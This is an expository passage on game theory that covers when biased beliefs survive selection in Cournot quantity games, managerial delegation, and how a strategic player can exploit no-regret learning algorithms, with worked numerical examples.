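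The limit is higher in some other markets. It depends on how strongly output affects the price and how closely the firms' signals match:

| r | Limit when ψ = 0.578 | Limit as ψ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.24% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 7.3% |
| Very large | 0.83% | 12.5% |

With the information in He and Libgober's numerical case, the limit stays below 1% however large r is. It can be much higher when ψ is close to 1, but the firms' signals are then almost the same, so an entrant has little room to overestimate their similarity. Projection bias may therefore be unable to reach the limit in markets where the limit is high.

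If every firm in the numerical case shared the biased belief that κ was 0.47 and learned r from the others, each would earn about 0.59% less than the original residents. That loss is 13 times the largest gain the bias can give a rare entrant. A firm with correct beliefs in this population would earn slightly less still, because the biased firms would produce even more when competing with it.

For this game, the case that projection bias would spread through higher profits is weak, even though the propositions are correct. The evidence for the learning effect is better. A firm that has to learn r benefits from the opposite error to a firm that doesn't, even if the advantage is small.

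## When does the Stackelberg limit stop holding?

The Stackelberg payoff is the most an entrant can earn from residents who know what it will do and best respond to it. This limit doesn't apply to what entrants earn from each other, from residents who can't recognise them, or from rivals who are still learning how to respond. In some of these cases entrants lose their advantage, and in others they earn more than a Stackelberg leader could.

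### When entrants become common

In the market with m = 12 and b = g = 1, entrants that always make 6 units earn nothing when matched with each other, so they earn more than residents only while their share of the population is below 2/11. Above that share, residents earn more, so selection moves the share toward 2/11 from either side. He and Libgober call such a mix a stable population share. At 2/11, both types earn 14.7, less than the 16 that everyone earned before any entrants arrived.

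He and Libgober illustrate a stable mix with a game in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. Each pass raises their combined payoff but lowers the passer's own payoff if the other player stops next. Players with correct beliefs stop at once. Entrants who think their opponent stops with the same probability at every turn keep passing, which can leave both players better off. With ten turns, a gain of 1 from each pass and a loss of 2 for the passer if the other player stops next, entrants make up 75% of the stable mix in the equilibrium where passing lasts longest.

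In the quantity game, milder entrants can spread further. One that always makes 5 units earns 17.5 against residents and 10 against its own kind, and it earns more than residents do until its share reaches 40%. But no entrant with a fixed quantity other than the Nash quantity can take over completely. When nearly everyone is such an entrant, a rare resident faces the same output as the entrants do but best responds to it, so it earns more.

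Entrants who believe the slope of demand is half its true value don't have this weakness, because they produce less against each other than against residents. The table compares them with entrants who always produce 6 units.

| Entrants' share | Always make 6: entrants | Always make 6: residents | Believe in ½: entrants | Believe in ½: residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
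| One half | 9 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Close to 1 | 0 | 9 | 11.52 | 10.24 |

Once the entrants who believe in ½ dominate, each produces 4.8 units when matched with another entrant. An entrant earns 17.92 against a rare resident, so the limit of 18 still holds in those matches, but it doesn't prevent a whole population from earning less than the Nash payoff.

### Owners who hire managers

Two firms also end up making 4.8 units each in the theory of managerial delegation, which explains why an owner who cares only about profit might reward a manager for something else, such as sales. John Vickers introduced the theory in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas developed it in two papers in 1987.

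Suppose the owner of firm 1 rewards its manager for profit plus s for each unit sold. The manager then acts as if the unit cost were s lower. If firm 2's manager simply maximises profit, the best bonus for firm 1 is s = 3. Firm 1 then makes 6 units, firm 2 makes 3, and firm 1 earns the Stackelberg payoff of 18, leaving aside what it pays the manager. If firm 2 also offers a bonus, s′, the best bonus for firm 1 is 3 − s′/4. In equilibrium both owners therefore choose 2.4, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. With a unit cost of 8, a contract that puts 70% weight on profit and 30% on sales revenue has the same effect as a bonus of 2.4.

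The outputs match those of two entrants who believe the slope of demand is ½, because each owner expects the rival's manager to cut output by half a unit for every unit its own firm adds. After that cut, an extra unit lowers the price by only ½, and the owner picks a bonus based on this smaller effect.

A bonus raises a manager's output by the same amount whatever the rival makes. Once both bonuses are 2.4, neither owner wants to change theirs, and each firm's output stays at 4.8. A manager who believes the slope is ½ instead re-estimates the margin whenever prices change, and cuts output by two thirds of a unit for every unit the rival adds. The rival therefore gains by choosing an even more aggressive manager, so the contest between wrong slopes drives both outputs towards 6.

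In the 1987 papers, when firms set prices, owners want managers who are less aggressive than a profit maximiser. Both firms then charge more and earn more than at the Nash equilibrium. The same happens when both firms underestimate how sensitive their customers are to price.

The manager could also be software. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study firms that tell their learning algorithms what a unit costs and let the algorithms choose quantities. If its rival reports costs truthfully, a firm earns the most by understating its own cost. In the units of the running example, it understates the cost by 3 and earns 18 instead of 16. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each understates its cost by 2.4 and earns 11.52. The rival doesn't have to see the false report, because its algorithm learns from the other algorithm's output and cuts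 its own in response. In Cournot games with linear demand, the average play of such algorithms approaches the Nash equilibrium of the game with the reported costs.

### An error that pays only when it is common

Entrants may also do badly when rare and well when common. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal and illustrate it with an investment game. Each of two players invests 1 or 2. Productivity is the sum of the two investments plus some noise, and a player earns its own investment times productivity, minus a cost if it invested 2. If this cost is 5.5, a player's average payoffs are:

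| | Rival invests 1 | Rival invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player invests 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player invests 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Investing 1 is better whatever the rival does, so residents with correct beliefs always invest 1 and earn 2 from each other. Entrants believe that productivity is total investment times a multiplier, minus 6. The true multiplier is 1 and nothing is subtracted, but the entrants are certain of the 6 and learn only the multiplier.

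When entrants are rare, they learn from matches in which they invest 2 and a resident invests 1. Productivity averages 3, so they infer that the number is 3, because 3 × 3 − 6 = 3. They therefore expect to earn 0.5 against a resident by investing 2 and nothing by investing 1, so they keep investing 2. They earn 0.5 against residents and 2.5 against each other. Residents earn 2 against each other and 3 against entrants, so they do better against both types.

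When nearly all players are entrants, entrants learn mostly from matches in which both players invest 2. Productivity averages 4 in these matches, and the number they infer falls to 2.5. They still prefer to invest 2 against each other. Against a resident, they now expect to lose 2.5 by investing 2 and 1 by investing 1, so they invest 1. The rare resident no longer profits from a generous rival and earns 2, while the entrants earn 2.5 from each other.

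A Stackelberg leader in this game could earn at most 2, since an informed follower always invests 1. The entrants earn more because their rivals are other entrants, who don't best respond to the true payoffs.

He and Libgober prove that two dogmatic types can't show such a reversal. The outcome when two dogmatic types meet doesn't depend on how common each type is, so a type that does better against both opponents at one share does better at every share. Here the entrants' belief changes with the mix of opponents they face. If the noise is normally distributed, entrants earn less than residents when their share is below about 16%, and more when it is above about 43%. Selection alone wouldn't raise their share from below 16% to above 43%.

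### When residents cannot recognise entrants

Now suppose that residents can't tell which type they face, so they make the same quantity against everyone. When entrants are rare, that quantity is 4. An entrant that makes 6 units earns 12 instead of 18, and would have earned 16 by making 4. Entrants still earn less than residents when they are numerous enough for residents to respond to the higher average output. If residents make r units, they earn (6 − r)² more than an entrant that makes 6, and r is always between 3 and 4.

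The general argument, which He and Libgober give for a single game, is that when players can't see each other's types, residents and entrants face the same mix of opponents' actions. Residents with correct beliefs choose the best action against that mix, so no entrant can earn more than they do.

Earlier work had reached similar conclusions about preferences. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 that, when players can't observe each other's preferences, selection tends to favour those who care only about their own material payoff, provided the population is large compared with the groups that play together. In the same year, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that selection among unobservable preferences leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs, though players' preferences may still differ from those payoffs. Similarly, an entrant with a strange belief can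 survive in the quantity game as long as the belief leads it to make 4 units.

This doesn't conflict with the finding by Heifetz and colleagues that distortions can pay in nearly all games, because that finding requires opponents to know something about a player's distortion. They also showed that distortions can persist when opponents observe them imperfectly.

The running example shows how much partial recognition is worth. Suppose a resident recognises a rare entrant with probability p and best responds to it, and otherwise makes 4 units. The entrant's best fixed output is (8 − 2p)/(2 − p), which earns it

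16 + 2p²/(2 − p).

This is above 16 for any positive p, but the gain is small unless recognition is likely. At p = ½ the entrant should make 4.67 units, which gains it 0.33. At p = 0.1 the gain is only 0.01. An entrant that makes 6 units whatever p is needs p to be at least two thirds to earn 16 or more, the same threshold as for a leader whose rival may not see its output.

In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied the whole range from hidden to visible preferences. With hidden preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. But even a small chance of observing preferences can destabilise an equilibrium if both players could earn more at another outcome. The Nash outcome in the quantity game is such an equilibrium, since both firms would earn more by making 3 units each.

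With fully visible preferences, they found that a stable outcome must give players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike, which here is 18. Their argument allows entrants to have any preferences, including indifference between all actions. Indifferent entrants could make 4 units against residents, matching their payoff, and 3 against each other, so they would earn more than the residents without lowering the residents' payoff.

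### When like meets like

Cooperation has a better chance if entrants often meet each other even while they are rare. In the 2022 version of He and Libgober's paper, a player meets its own type with probability λ and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Matching is uniform when λ is 0, as in the earlier sections, and each type meets only itself when λ is 1.

This reverses which mistakes about demand are useful. Take rare entrants who are certain of a slope and learn the margin from prices, when the true slope is 1:

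| Slope they believe in | Payoff at λ = 0 | Payoff at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 18 | 11.52 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11.52 | 18 |

Entrants who believe the slope is 2 produce too little against residents. But if these entrants meet and learn only from each other, each makes 3 units and earns 18, as in the agreement that Cournot thought firms couldn't keep. Neither firm is tempted to produce more, because neither believes that doing so would raise its profit.

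Slightly underestimating the slope benefits entrants if λ, the share of their matches that are with each other, is below ½, and slightly overestimating it benefits them if λ is above ½. For larger errors to benefit them, λ must be further from ½. Believing the slope is ½ benefits entrants only if λ is below about 27%, and believing it is 2 benefits them only if λ is above about 73%.

He and Libgober find the same reversal in the market with private signals. If matching is uniform, projection bias helps entrants who have to learn r, the effect of output on the price. Proposition 5 of the 2022 paper shows that the opposite error is more profitable when each type meets only itself. Firms that neglect the correlation between signals produce less, which brings them closer to the output that maximises their joint profit. Of any two types that learn r, the one that believes the correlation is lower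 earns at least as much as the other, whatever their shares of the population. In the numerical case with r = 1 and κ = 0.3, firms that neglect correlation completely earn about 0.3% more than firms with correct beliefs. Perfect cooperation would earn them about 1.6% more.

As before, the result depends on entrants learning r. If they already know r, correlation neglect makes them produce more, and correct beliefs are stable against this error when each type meets only its own type.

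Cooperative entrants don't always benefit from meeting each other more often. In another of He and Libgober's examples, players with correct beliefs always choose action 1 and earn 0.25 each. Two players who both choose action 2 earn 0.4 each, but one who chooses it against action 1 earns only 0.2. The entrants are willing to choose action 2 together only if they hold an optimistic belief that their chance of success is 80%. The true chance is 40%, and the other belief they can hold is a pessimistic one that puts it at 10%.

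The pessimistic belief fits matches between entrants better, so these entrants would lose their optimism if they met only each other. Their matches with residents sustain the optimistic belief because it fits those matches exactly. The entrants therefore need enough matches with each other to profit from cooperation and enough with residents to stay optimistic. They earn more than residents when λ is between 0.25 and about 0.56. Residents earn more at both λ = 0 and λ = 1.

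### When the rival is still learning

The limit also assumes that residents have finished learning and best respond to what the entrant does. Computer scientists have studied what a player can earn against a rival that is still learning, over many rounds of the same game. The standard measure of a learning algorithm is its regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever its opponent does.

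Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that a player who knows the game can earn almost the Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret algorithm. Apart from some special cases with ties, the player only has to repeat a strategy very close to the leader's until the algorithm learns to best respond. Whether the player can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff depends on the game and the algorithm. It can't if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total or if the learner has only two actions, but it sometimes can if the learner has three.

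Their example, with the opponent's payoff first and a small reward of 0.01 in one cell, is:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg payoff is zero. The opponent earns 2 only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle.

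Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far, and the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. By halfway, Left would have earned the learner 5, Right nothing and Middle −500. Once the opponent switches, Left falls behind Right within a few rounds. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but its total takes all 500 remaining rounds to catch up with Right's, so the learner plays Right almost to the end. The opponent averages nearly 1 per round.

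Deng and colleagues proved that this works against every mean-based algorithm, which is one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Several popular methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of an action each time it does well.

The learner in the example has almost no regret at the end. It earned about zero in total, and would have earned about zero by playing Middle or Right throughout. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about this example, arguing that an opponent can exploit such a learner without causing it large regret.

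A stricter test, swap regret, does detect the problem. It measures how much the learner could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and using it every time it played that action. The learner in the example would have gained almost 500 by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's average swap regret shrinks to zero, an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg payoff against it in the long run. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such an algorithm in effect keeps a separate record for each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, soon finds that Middle would do better, and switches away from Right before the opponent has gained much.

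The limit may take a very long time to hold, though. Hartline gives a game in which the leader's limit is zero, but the leader earns 1 whenever the learner picks an action that slightly lowers the learner's own payoff. If the action lowers it by 0.01, a learner with an average regret of 0.01 per round can still be picking that action every round.

These results concern games with a finite number of actions, so they don't directly cover the quantity game. But a similar calculation shows that an opponent can exceed the limit there too. Suppose one firm best responds to the average of its rival's past outputs, and the rival makes 8 units per round for the first half of a long game and 5 for the second. In the first half, the learning firm makes 2 units and the rival earns 16 per round. After the rival cuts its output to 5, the learning firm raises its own only slowly, from 2 to 2.75 by the end,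 so the rival's profit jumps to 25 and then declines to 21.25. Over the whole game, the rival averages about 19.3 per round, more than the Stackelberg payoff of 18.

The learning firm again has almost no regret, because its average profit of 7.56 per round matches what the best fixed output, 2.75, would have earned. But in the second half it should have produced 3.5.

A firm with a shorter memory would have held its rival to the limit more effectively. If the firm responds only to the rival's output in the previous round, like the proprietors in Cournot's story, the rival earns q(6 − q + ½q′) in a round, where q is the rival's output in that round and q′ its output in the round before. Since q × q′ is never more than the average of q² and q′², the rival's long-run average profit can't exceed the average of ½·q(12 − q), which is at most 18.

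Finding the best way to exploit a learner may be much harder than finding one that works. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can always come close to the best sequence of actions against a mean-based algorithm, even for a player that knows exactly how the algorithm works. This is still true if the player can randomise, but not in zero-sum games, where best responding to the learner in each round is close to optimal.

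Mean-based learners are the easiest to exploit in theory, but they can be the hardest to lead if the player doesn't know their payoffs. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the number of rounds needed to find a strategy that earns close to the Stackelberg payoff can grow exponentially with the number of actions against some mean-based algorithms, but only polynomially against no-swap-regret algorithms.

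Other kinds of games need other tests. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) introduces a version of swap regret for a broader class of games, including those with private information, and proves that an algorithm is safe from manipulation in that class exactly when this regret vanishes. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) studies players whose total spending is limited by a budget. Its algorithm limits any opponent to a budget-adjusted Stackelberg payoff, plus an error that becomes negligible per round. An opponent can get roughly this payoff by playing a fixed strategy and switching at most once to another.

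Facing several learners can leave a player worse or better off. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff. The usual definition of that payoff assumes that the followers settle on a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which no-regret learners need not do.

The player may also be able to manipulate several learners that would each be safe alone. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) have in mind a marketplace where sellers use pricing algorithms and the owner knows more than the sellers. They show that the owner may gain by varying its strategy over time even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret. They also construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, without any shared source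 of randomness. These algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which can be impractically slow in large games. They prove that no method with the same guarantees can avoid this difficulty in general.
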